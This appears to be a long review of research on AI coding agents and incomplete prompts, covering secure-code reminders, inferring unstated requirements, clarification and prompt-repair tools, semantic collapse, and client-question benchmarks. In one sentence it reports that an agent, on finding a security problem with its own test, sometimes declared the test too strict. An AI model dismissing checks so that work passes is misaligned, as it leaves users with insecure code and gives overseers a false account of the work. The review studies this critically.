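| General reminder | Follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities |
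| Specific reminder | The same, plus a list describing each weakness that could affect this application |

Without a security reminder, OpenAI's o1 wrote working code for 60% of the tasks, the highest rate of any model. o3-mini had the best combined score, with code that both worked and was secure for 35% of the tasks. The general reminder helped the three reasoning models considerably but did not significantly improve the others. Every model got its best combined score with the specific reminder, though that reminder generally reduced the number of working programs.

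One application, a web calculator, receives text such as "1 + 2*3" and returns the result. Without a reminder about security, Qwen2.5 72B passed the text to `eval`, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. An attacker could send a command instead of a sum, and the server would run it with full administrator rights. When the prompt included security instructions, the same model wrote a longer program that accepted only numbers and basic arithmetic.

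The models in that experiment are now well behind the best. Wu and colleagues tried a general reminder on newer ones, adding one sentence that asked for secure code without plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working, no reminder | Working, reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
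| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the gain was large and the code worked almost as often as before. GPT-5.6-Sol secured about 97 more tasks when given a sentence that contained no information about the individual programs. It could already write these protections but hadn't done so unprompted.

Wu and colleagues think the remaining failures show that models lack knowledge of secure coding. The failures could also come from missing information about the application. Results for information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed very low with the reminder, and "be secure" doesn't specify which data are private or which addresses are off limits. Adding a specific reminder, as in *BaxBench*, would help distinguish these explanations.

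More specific advice has had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues told agents which type of weakness each SusVibes task involved, or asked them to identify it. Security improved, but the share of working code fell by 7 percentage points.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) shows how this trade-off can make a method look better than it is. The researchers gave a model written security requirements for 28 *BaxBench* tasks. With the requirements, 86% of the working programs resisted every attack, up from 65% without a reminder. But the number of programs that both worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18. These figures imply that the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, which accounts for most of the apparent improvement.

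Hinting that security matters doesn't seem to be enough to make models write secure code. In *SECDRIFT*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) compared neutral requests with requests that placed the code in a critical industry, such as nuclear power or healthcare. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those from industry prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scanners are a weak measure, however. Two reviewers examined 90 programs from categories in which the scanners had found nothing and judged 24 of them vulnerable.

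### Which unstated requirements can an agent infer?

If an agent leaves out a protection, it may have had no way of knowing that the user wanted it. Yao and colleagues try to settle such cases by using the coding models themselves as readers of the prompt. They write an extra test for a requirement *q* that the benchmark's official tests don't check, and make sure the reference solution passes it. A model "skips" *q* if most of its submissions that passed the official tests fail the extra one. The measure is

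ρ(*q*) = (models that skip *q*) / (models with at least one submission that passed the official tests)

Suppose five models have passing submissions for the bank-transfer function. If one of them usually allows overdrafts and four refuse them, ρ is 0.2 for the overdraft rule. If four of the five keep no log, ρ is 0.8 for logging. Yao and colleagues then apply these rules:

| Requirement | ρ(*q*) | Does a submission without it count as wrong? |
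| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated in the prompt | Any value | Yes |
| Unstated, and most models don't skip it | At most 0.5 | Yes, because a reader can infer it |
| Unstated, and most models skip it | Above 0.5 | No, because the prompt is at fault |

By this test, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, had at least one requirement of the last kind. So did 3 of 13 tasks from a second benchmark and both tasks from a third.

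One DeepSWE task asks for a value called `is_following_end` in a scrolling text display, without defining it. The name could mean that the display is at the end, or that it is at the end and will scroll automatically when new text arrives. All 30 submissions used the first meaning, but the reference solution used the second.

The other task adds alerts to a monitoring tool, which reports a recovery after a set number of successful checks. With that number set to two, all seven submissions reported a count of two at recovery. The reference solution reset the counter first and reported zero. Both designs are reasonable, and the prompt doesn't specify which to use.

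The rule is less convincing when models skip a requirement for some other reason. Yao and colleagues point out that test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour that the tests don't check. If no test attempts an overdraft, a model in training earns the same reward for a transfer function with or without an overdraft check. An agent's built-in instructions also often include a request for minimal changes. Models might therefore identify a requirement and still leave it out, or they might all misread the prompt in the same way. Compagna, like Wu and colleagues, also suggests that training rewards working code more than secure code, but none of the three studies trained models with different rewards to test this.

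Under this rule, most of the missing protections in Wu and colleagues' results would count as defects in the prompt. At least three of the six agents produced working, secure code on only 101 of the 450 tasks, and none did on 252. The missing `file://` check would count as a prompt defect because every agent skipped it. But GPT-5.6-Sol improved after a general reminder, so a model that skips a protection may still be able to infer it. Running the same task with and without a reminder would be a useful addition to the rule.

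The classification also changes as models are updated. A requirement that most agents skip today may later become inferable, even though the prompt and the user's needs stay the same.

### Whose fault is the omission?

Responsibility for a missing requirement depends mostly on who could have known about it. Users are responsible for specifying choices that only they can make, such as a bank's log format or a rotator's enable codes. An agent could ask about these but can't infer them.

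It's harder to blame users for leaving out ordinary security. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) asks why secure code isn't an implicit requirement of every request, giving the example of storing passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. If users have to ask for this, they need the security knowledge they hoped the model would supply. Vero and colleagues likewise consider their specific reminder unrealistic, because developers often can't list every relevant weakness in advance.

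Some agents meet such requirements unprompted. The specification for one of Wu and colleagues' tasks never mentioned the danger of users inserting their own commands into a system command, but four of the six agents built the command in a way that prevented this. Claude Fable 5 said it chose its method to prevent such attacks. The other two agents left the program open to them. Kimi-K3's failures are even harder to excuse, because when one of its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes decided that the test was too strict.

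The prompt left the scrolling value undefined, and one more sentence would have made its meaning clear. Both sides acted reasonably, since the author had one meaning in mind and may not have noticed the other, and the agents chose a sensible reading.

A model can often infer only some of the access rules that a prompt leaves out. It can infer that strangers shouldn't read a customer's invoice, but not whether the shop's accountants should. When the rule is unclear, restricting access is safer. If only the customer can open the page, an accountant will complain and someone can change the rule, but if everyone can open it, the shop may not find out until the data have leaked. Wu and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 tended instead to allow access by default when the specification was ambiguous.

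## When every sampled program makes the same wrong guess

All 30 submissions for the scrolling display gave `is_following_end` the same meaning, which differed from the one in the reference solution. Such agreement is a problem for several tools meant to detect incomplete prompts. These tools have a model write many programs from one prompt, run them all on the same inputs, and group the programs that return the same outputs. They treat the prompt as incomplete if there are several groups and as clear if there is only one.

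Suppose ten versions of the transfer function each try to send 80 euros from an account holding 50. Six raise an error, three allow the overdraft, and one sends 50 euros. The tool can detect from these differences that the prompt lacks a rule for overdrafts, without being told what the rule should be. If the test had used 20 euros, all ten would have given the same result, so the method also needs inputs that make the programs behave differently.

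### Turning disagreement into questions

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built an early tool of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes some test inputs, and the tool makes many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. The model writes several solutions, and the tool runs them on these inputs. If all the outputs match, the tool returns one of the solutions and asks nothing.
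3. If the outputs differ, the tool picks one solution from each group. The model compares them, looks for the part of the prompt that allows the difference, and writes questions about it.
4. The tool adds the questions and the user's answers to the prompt, and the model writes the final program.

One MBPP task is to write a function that sorts a list. Without the tool, ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted in descending order and failed the tests. With it, the model asked whether the order should be ascending or descending, and then wrote a correct program. GPT-Engineer, a rival tool that asks questions about every prompt, asked five questions, including which programming language to use, although the prompt already contained a Python function header.

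ClarifyGPT found disagreement on 140 of 427 MBPP tasks and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with Python experience answered them, and GPT-4's pass@1 over all the tasks rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The participants could see each task's unit tests, so their answers were probably better than a typical user's. But the score also rose from 51.5% to 60.2% on a version of the benchmark with about 100 tests per task, so the gain didn't come only from repeating the tests they saw.

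### Turning disagreement into edits

SpecFix, a tool by Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, edits the prompt without asking the user anything. It measures disagreement by semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of programs in group *i*. The entropy is 0 if all the programs behave alike and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 if they form two equal groups. SpecFix also counts how many of the prompt's worked examples the programs reproduce.

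SpecFix samples 20 programs. If at least one group reproduces every example, the tool selects the largest such group. If none does, the model repairs a program from the largest group until it matches the examples. The model then compares the selected program with the rejected ones and makes a small edit to the prompt that favours the selected behaviour. SpecFix repeats this up to three times.

One prompt asks for the surface area of a pyramid but doesn't say whether the height is vertical or measured along a sloping face (the slant height). For a square base with sides of 3 and a height of 4, the area is 33 if 4 is the slant height and about 34.6 if it is the vertical height. All the programs DeepSeek-V3 wrote gave the same results, so ClarifyGPT would not have asked for clarification. SpecFix detected the mistake because the programs failed the example in the prompt. It then added to the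 prompt that the height was the slant height, and every new program passed.

SpecFix rewrote 24% of the prompts in HumanEval and MBPP. Averaged over three models and both benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 81.8% to 85.4%. Jia and colleagues call this an absolute gain of 4.3%, but by their own scores that is the relative gain, and the absolute gain is 3.6 points. Simply asking the models to find and resolve ambiguities lowered the score in all six model-benchmark pairs, much as blind repair did in hardware.

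Most of SpecFix's gain seems to come from matching the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, reducing disagreement alone raised the score by 0.9%, matching the examples alone raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. It is evidently much easier to get a model to settle on one reading than on the right one. In the first of three runs, the edits reduced disagreement for 316 of the 389 rewritten prompts, but the pass rate rose for only 118 and fell for 44.

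### Agreement on a wrong program

In July 2026, Richter and Papadakis tested the assumption behind these tools, that an underspecified prompt leads to programs with different behaviour. They call two programs equivalent on a set of test inputs if both give the same output for every input in the set. Semantic collapse occurs when repeated sampling yields only equivalent programs, even though the prompt allows other readings. The collapse is benign if the shared behaviour is what the user intended and detrimental if it isn't, but someone who sees only the programs can't tell which.

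To detect collapse, they sample programs one at a time, up to a limit *k*:

1. Start with an empty list of representative programs.
2. Have the model write a program, and run it on every input in *T*.
3. Compare its outputs with those of each program on the list. If they match one of them, discard the new program. Otherwise, add it to the list.
4. If the list now contains two programs, stop, because the model has not collapsed.
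5. If *k* programs have produced only one entry, conclude that it has.

The procedure fails on MBPP/294, which asks for the maximum value in a mixed list. Given the list [3, 7.5, "cat", 5], Claude Sonnet 4.5's first program ignores "cat" and returns 7.5, the largest number, so the procedure keeps that program. Later programs may use different code, but they also return 7.5, so the procedure discards them. It reaches its limit with only one program kept, and a tool like ClarifyGPT returns that program without asking the user a question. But the benchmark's tests require the largest whole number, which is 5. Both readings give the same answer on a list without decimals, so a user could try the function several times without noticing the error.

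The limit *k* determines how rare an alternative the procedure is likely to find. If each new program has probability *ε* of behaving differently, the chance that *k* programs all miss the alternative is (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. Keeping this chance at or below *δ* requires

*k* = ⌈log *δ* / log(1 − *ε*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The bound comes from Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*. For *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.1, the fraction is 28.4, so *k* is 29. After 29 matching programs, one can be 95% confident that the model does something else less than 10% of the time.

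For *ε* = 0.01, *k* is 299, the same as the number of trial transfers needed to find a one-in-a-hundred fault. Richter and Papadakis estimate that sampling about 300 programs for each of 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They mostly used *k* = 10, which rules out, at 95% confidence, only alternatives that appear more than 26% of the time. Some of the collapses they count would therefore disappear with more samples. With GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP prompts, going from 10 programs to 25 cut detrimental collapse from 11.1% of tasks to 8.5%. But sampling more programs won't reveal a wrong guess that the model makes every time.

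### How often models collapse

On the original benchmarks, detrimental collapse affected about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10–16% of MBPP tasks and 18–32% of LiveCodeBench tasks, depending on the model. For the altered prompts from the deletion experiments, the table shows how often all ten programs agreed, whether they were right or wrong:

| Altered prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
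| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| MBPP, ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| HumanEval, constraint removed | 86.6% | 76.2% | 89.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, constraint removed | 50.0% | 53.3% | 44.5% |

Qwen3-32B's results should be treated with some caution because its printed pass rates on the incomplete prompts are identical to GPT-4.1-mini's at all four sample sizes, which looks like a copying error.

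Many of these collapses are benign, especially on HumanEval, where the models still solved most tasks. Across the three models and the three kinds of altered MBPP prompt, detrimental collapse affected 23–55% of tasks. The 55% figure comes from contradictory prompts, so it isn't evidence about omissions.

For GPT-4.1-mini, the detrimental cases can be separated by type of defect:

| Prompts | Detrimental collapse, original | Detrimental collapse, altered |
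| --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP, incomplete | 11.1% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, ambiguous | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.1% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval, constraint removed | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, constraint removed | 32.4% | 31.9% |

The increase from 11.1% to 32.3% is the largest one due to missing requirements, but Larbi and colleagues found that these prompts often led to crashes, and ten programs that crash on the same inputs can look as if they agree. The increase on HumanEval, from 5 to 18 of 164 tasks, is cleaner evidence because those prompts had lost only one constraint.

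Taking more samples also did little to recover the missing requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote at least one correct program in 25 attempts for 85.2% of the original MBPP tasks, but for only 47.6% of the incomplete versions. For the other 52.4% of incomplete versions, no method of choosing among the 25 programs could succeed, because none of them was correct.

### How many cases the questions miss

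To see how this affects clarification tools, Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations in the style of ClarifyGPT. GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten programs and asked a question if they disagreed. Another model, which had access to the intended program, answered as the user. This process repeated until all ten programs agreed.

| Prompts | Pass rate without questions | Pass rate after questions | Wrong and no question asked |
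| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval, constraint removed | 71.4% | 82.9% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, constraint removed | 25.2% | 26.4% | 31.9% |

On the incomplete MBPP prompts, the model's questions closed more than two-fifths of the gap to the 75.8% it scored with the original prompts. But on about 122 of the 378 tasks, it gave the user a wrong program without asking anything. These failures make up two-thirds of the tasks that were still wrong at the end.

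The remaining third failed even though the model asked at least one question. Richter and Papadakis think this is partly because the questions come from differences between the model's own programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists, and the user has no chance to mention the real problem.

They also report that detrimental collapse on the incomplete prompts rose from 32.3% before any questions to 48.7% after up to ten. A conversation ends only when the programs agree, so every task still wrong at the end counts as a detrimental collapse, including those where the programs had disagreed at first. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the questions made things worse.

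### Missing requirements or hard problems?

LiveCodeBench has the highest rate of detrimental collapse on original prompts, but it is the weakest evidence about omissions. Collapse by definition requires a prompt that allows more than one reading, and Richter and Papadakis didn't check each original task for this before counting it. When all ten programs make the same mistake on a contest problem, the problem may be fully specified and the programs simply wrong, with no second reading to ask about.

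Removing a constraint hardly changed the rate on LiveCodeBench: the three models' rates were 0.92 to 1.00 times those with the original prompts. This result alone isn't decisive, because Akli and colleagues found that models can often recover a deleted constraint from elsewhere in these long prompts. But it does show that the deletions didn't cause the 32%.

Better evidence comes from Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*. They sampled 100 programs for each of 219 LiveCodeBench tasks, half from GPT-4o and half from Claude 3 Haiku, and grouped them by behaviour. When the largest group was wrong, they read the programs to find out why. The numbers of tasks they removed for each cause are as follows:

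| Problem with the largest group | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Valid approach, but too slow | 52 |
| Small slip or unfinished code | 22 |
| Wrong algorithm | 17 |
| Overlooked a detail of the specification | 14 |
| Task accepts several different answers | 7 |

None of these categories covers requirements missing from the prompt, though the researchers weren't looking for omissions. The 14 overlooked details, such as limits on an array or a rule about divisibility, were in the prompt. The models are old, and the largest group rarely needed to contain all 100 programs, so the proportions may not hold in the later experiment. Still, the proportions suggest that most shared failures on LiveCodeBench come from the difficulty of the problems.

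The rate of detrimental collapse also depends on the test inputs. When Richter and Papadakis used model-generated inputs instead of the benchmark's own, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell by almost half on the altered LiveCodeBench prompts but rose slightly on most of the other altered benchmarks. They suggest that the generated inputs better match the model's understanding of the task. Another possibility is that the official tests include inputs so large that many slow programs fail in the same way.

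The case that omissions cause detrimental collapse therefore rests on MBPP and HumanEval, where the rate rose after information was removed from the prompt.

### What agreement is still good for

Disagreement between programs remains a reliable sign that something is wrong. Valentin and colleagues define incoherence, *I*, as the probability that two sampled programs give different outputs on a random input, and error, *E*, as the probability that one program's output is wrong. If only one output is correct, two programs can't disagree unless at least one of them is wrong, so

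*I* ≤ 2*E*

If two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, they must be wrong on at least 10% on average. Low disagreement doesn't show that programs are correct, because ten identical programs that are wrong on every input have an incoherence (rate of disagreement) of 0 and an error of 1. High disagreement doesn't show that the prompt omitted something. The programs may disagree because one written from a complete prompt has an ordinary bug, or because they differ in a detail that doesn't matter to the user, in which case there is no error.

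Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models. On average, the programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where they made errors. When the programs agreed on an MBPP task, they were still wrong on an average of 19% of inputs, compared with 30% over all tasks. With GPT-4o, comparing two programs detected errors on 40% of the MBPP tasks that had them, and comparing 50 programs raised this to 81%. Making the sampling more random also helped, with almost no extra computation.

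Agreement can also help choose a program, as it did for hardware designs, or decide whether to return one at all. Ravuri and Amarasinghe returned a program only if its group was large enough. On LiveCodeBench, about 65% of individual programs were wrong, but with a suitable size threshold, their method answered 36.8% of the tasks with an error rate of 2%. These results are somewhat optimistic because they chose the threshold using the same tasks and excluded the seven that accept several answers.

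On HumanEval, only four wrong programs passed the threshold, and in all four the models had misunderstood the prompt. One task is to sort whole numbers by the sum of their digits. The prompt doesn't explain that the first digit of a negative number counts as negative, so the digits of −12 sum to −1 + 2 = 1. After Ravuri and Amarasinghe added a sentence explaining this and included another number in the example, the model consistently solved the task.

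The original example contained −12 and placed it before 11, whose digits add up to 2. A program that ignored the minus sign would give −12 a sum of 3 and put it after 11. Running the agreed program on the prompt's example would reveal that mistake, even if all the samples had made it. The one-sentence request for a bank transfer has no example, so it can't be checked this way.

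## Building whole programs from a short client request

Clarification tools that compare sample programs ask no questions when all the samples contain the same wrong assumption. A coding agent can instead read the client's request, work out what is missing, and ask about it before writing the program, as a human contractor does. This doesn't depend on differences between programs, but the agent has to notice the gap by itself.

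Early tests of whether models ask for clarification used short exercises. For *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) altered the 164 HumanEval problems by hand and told models to reply with either code or questions. The models wrote code without asking anything in more than 60% of their replies. One original problem is to add 1 to every number in a list, and its incomplete version asks for the list "with elements incremented" and gives no examples. Writing code without asking may do no harm there, since 1 is the obvious guess.

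In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of problems in open-source Python projects. They gave the full reports to a simulated user who answered the agents' questions. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports. The simulated user could also tell the agent which files to change, so some of the recovery may have come from information that wasn't in the full reports.

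In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems and let six models ask one question at a time. Even when the models could ask questions, their pass@1 was 7.8 to 19.8 points lower than with the complete descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, although the average problem lacked 1.65 details.

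Some of those failures happen because the model overlooks information that the prompt still contains. One problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes a card. The researchers deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack always has at least one card, though this guarantee follows from the two numbers. The model asked no clarifying questions and wrote a program that ignored the 100 cards, started with an empty stack, and crashed.

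In all these tests, the missing information concerned one function or one change to existing code. A client who asks for a whole program usually leaves out far more.

### Rebuilding open-source projects from a vague request

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, asked agents to rebuild 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages. They made each task in four steps:

1. An agent studies a project whose own tests pass. It writes a full requirement document that describes which inputs lead to which outputs, with a few examples.
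2. The agent turns the project's tests into pairs of inputs and expected outputs, which can check a new program whatever its internal structure. A second round adds harder cases, such as boundary values.
3. A model playing a non-technical manager cuts the document down to a short request. The average length falls from 6,764 tokens (pieces of words) to 276, or about 4% of the original.
4. The details that the request hides go into a set of records. Each record holds an answer and several phrases that should bring it up.

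The agent under test gets the short request and may ask a simulated client up to 16 questions. The client is another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which may answer only from the records. One reply can cover three points, and a request has just over 20 gaps on average, so 16 questions are enough in principle. The agent is told to ask before coding and that anything left unclear will turn into bugs.

These requests are vaguer than many real ones. The manager's instructions call for one or two references that only an insider would understand and forbid the exact keywords of the hidden constraints. The simulated client is instructed to release information "grudgingly, like squeezing toothpaste".

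The six models ran in Claude Code, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands:

| Model | Test cases passed | Hidden constraints recovered | Projects with wrong outputs | Projects with missing outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 69.6% | 387 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 73.7% | 443 | 179 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.0% | 56.3% | 291 | 121 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.6% | 63.9% | 387 | 186 |
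| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.8% | 57.7% | 304 | 93 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.8% | 44.3% | 89 | 63 |

The first column gives partial credit, unlike pass@1. Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 projects passed every test case.

The last two columns count projects with missing outputs, where some test cases ran but others produced nothing, and projects with wrong outputs, where some results differed from the expected ones. Many projects had both. MiniMax-M2.5 has low counts because most of its projects could not be tested: 209 failed to build or run, and 189 lacked the script that starts the tests.

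Wrong outputs were far more common than missing ones, but many features could still have been missing, because a missing feature can produce a wrong output. Suppose a client wants a file parser to reject malformed lines, and the agent never learns this. The parser will probably return something for a malformed line anyway, and the test will record a wrong output. The missing-output column mostly counts features that are absent altogether.

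### Why having all the answers didn't close the gap

An agent can fail here because it didn't ask the right questions or because it couldn't use the answers. Peng and colleagues separated these causes by adding every recoverable answer to the short request before the agent started, so it had nothing left to ask. They did this on the 50 smallest projects and compared the results with those from the full requirement document.

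Four of the six models (all but Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5) still did worse than with the full document. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the form of the answers. The full document describes each feature in one place, with its rules and an example. The added records are separate answers to separate questions, so the agent has to work out which feature each one belongs to, keep track of them all, and turn them into a design.

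The records may also contain slightly less information than the full documents. GPT-5.5 compared each short request and its records with the corresponding full document and judged all 50 pairs equivalent, but the similarity scores it gave averaged 0.952, and a score as low as 0.90 could count as equivalent. The missing information could include a rule that the tests check. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 build every project from the full documents and corrected the text where the builds revealed mistakes, which gave those documents another advantage. Testing the same records rearranged into an ordinary document, with nothing added, would show how much the form matters.

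Other results from the same study suggest that agents have trouble using what they learn. When GLM-5.1 could ask 8, 16 or 24 questions on the smaller projects, the share of hidden constraints it recovered rose with each increase, from 57.9% to 71.4%. The share of test cases it passed rose from 22.9% to 37.4%, then fell to 34.4%. That drop is small for a sample of 50 projects, but there's no sign that the last eight questions helped. GPT-5.5 recovered slightly more constraints in OpenHands, another agent program, than in Claude Code (76.8% against 73.2%), but it passed far fewer test cases (31.5% against 53.3%).

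The largest improvement came from ready-made tests. Normally, an agent has to ask the client for example cases and build its own test files from the replies. When Peng and colleagues put the files in GLM-5.1's workspace, its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, while the share of constraints it recovered by asking fell slightly. They attribute the gain to the form of the information, since the agent could have obtained the same examples from the client. The files probably supplied some new information too, because an agent doesn't always ask for every example it could get. The files also let the agent check its program immediately and correct it.

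### Software that clients paid for

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used requests from real clients, whereas those in the rebuilding experiment came from finished programs. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and each client had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read the original requests and the conversations that followed, and listed the requirements that mattered for delivery. The researchers kept jobs that could run on a local computer, and replaced the clients' accounts and data with artificial ones.

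In the conversations where real clients revealed requirements after the initial request, an average of 69.2% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, so even a freelancer who asks questions at the start may not learn all of them.

Each test has two stages. First, the agent reads the incomplete request, looks through the supplied files, and questions a simulated client for as long as it likes. It may not write the program yet. When it decides that it knows enough, the system freezes the conversation and starts two separate runs from it:

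- In one run, the agent answers questions about the requirements. There are 512 across the 100 tasks, and a judge model marks each answer correct, partial or incorrect.
- In the other run, the agent writes the program without further help from the client. The task counts as completed only if the program passes every hidden test.

The runs have to be separate because a question can reveal a requirement. For a booking system, one question might be which cancellations qualify for a refund. An agent that saw this before writing the program would realise that some cancellations don't qualify, even if it had never thought to ask the client.

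GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks, the most of the nine models, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. GLM-5.3 Flash came last with 39%. The 95% intervals for the top three overlap heavily, so their order could easily change with another set of tasks.

### How much of the gap questions close

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the questions by running two of the cheaper models on the same 100 tasks under three conditions. In the first, the agent had the incomplete request and the supplied files but no client. In the second, which was the normal procedure, it could also question the client. In the third, it received the complete requirements at the start.

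| Tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the incomplete request cost 75 − 6 = 69 percentage points, and asking questions won back 49 − 6 = 43 of them. The share of the gap that the questions closed is

(49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43 / 69 = 62.3%

For GLM-5.3 Flash, it is (39 − 5) / (71 − 5) = 34 / 66, or 51.5%. The two models failed 25% and 29% of the tasks even with complete requirements, and asking more questions would not have fixed those failures.

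The result looks different if each requirement counts separately. Li and colleagues also report feature coverage, meaning the number of required features a program implements divided by the number required, averaged over the tasks:

| Feature coverage | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 37.5% | 36.0% |
| Questions before coding | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| Complete requirements | 93.2% | 91.1% |

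By this measure, questions closed 81% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 76% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Both calculations are right, but the first counts only programs that meet every requirement. A task has about five requirements, and a program with an 83% chance of meeting each one has only a 39% chance of meeting all five. A client who can ask for corrections after delivery may care more about the second table, since a program missing one feature is much closer to finished than one missing four.

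When the agent can't ask questions, its scores probably exaggerate the number of missing features. The hidden tests call the program in a fixed way and require results in a fixed format, and the agent has to learn some of these details from the client. Without asking, it may write a working refund rule but put it at a web address that the tests don't use. The rule would then fail the tests, even though a client would consider the wrong address a minor annoyance. Some of the 43 points that GPT-5.6 Luna gained by asking must come from details like this.

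### Requirements that agents explained but didn't implement

Both runs start from the same conversation, so the researchers could compare an agent's explanation of a requirement with its program's behavior. For 6.1% to 7.8% of the 512 requirements, depending on the model, the agent explained the requirement correctly but its program failed the corresponding test.

These percentages are similar for every model, but they account for very different shares of the failures. The table uses counts that follow from the paper's percentages:

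| Model | Requirements that failed the tests | Of these, explained correctly | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 39 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 35 | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 119 | 40 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 31 | 33% |

Most of the best model's remaining failures were on requirements it could explain, so asking better questions would fix few of them. The weaker models could still improve a lot by finding out what the client wanted.

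In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna explained a rule correctly but wrote a program that broke it. The client's software takes a list of past records. The model explained that malformed data should raise an error, while an empty list is valid and should give an empty result. But its program first converted any input to a list, so an empty dictionary, which is the wrong type and should have raised an error, became an empty list and gave an empty result.

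The reverse also happened in another task, where a filter that matches nothing should return an empty list. GPT-5.6 Luna left this out when it explained the filter, and the judge marked the answer as partial, but the model's program handled the case correctly.

A correct explanation doesn't prove that the agent had the requirement in mind while coding. It may have inferred the rule only when the question directed it to the topic, and the coding run included no such question. In some of the 39 failures in GPT-6 Astra's row, the agent may therefore never have considered the requirement, rather than forgotten it.

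Even among the hidden requirements that the client had fully described by the end of the conversation, the models explained 2.8–6.4% incorrectly and another 2.4–14.9% only in part. The models also stopped asking early. Excluding unusually short and long conversations, the client had fully described an average of 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The models could infer some of the others from the supplied files.

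### Asking before coding or along the way

It seems sensible to let an agent ask whenever a question comes up. Li and colleagues tried this with the same two models, allowing them to alternate between coding and talking to the client:

| Tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Questions at any time | 26% | 13% |

The agents that could ask questions at any time also explained the requirements less accurately afterwards. Li and colleagues suspect that new answers kept changing the agents' earlier assumptions, and that the agents confused the old assumptions with the new ones. A simpler possibility is that agents start coding too soon when they can always ask later, and then never ask. Comparing the number of questions asked in each condition would help decide between these explanations.

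The result seems at first to conflict with *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), who designed tasks in which many gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. For instance, a database question asks for the number of "quick" pit stops in motor races, but nothing defines "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in such database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

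But the agents that asked all their questions before coding could also look through the files first. The two results are consistent if exploring before asking helps and starting to build before getting answers hurts. Similarly, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked about four questions per task, while Qwen 3 Coder started asking immediately and needed about six to get a similar amount of information.

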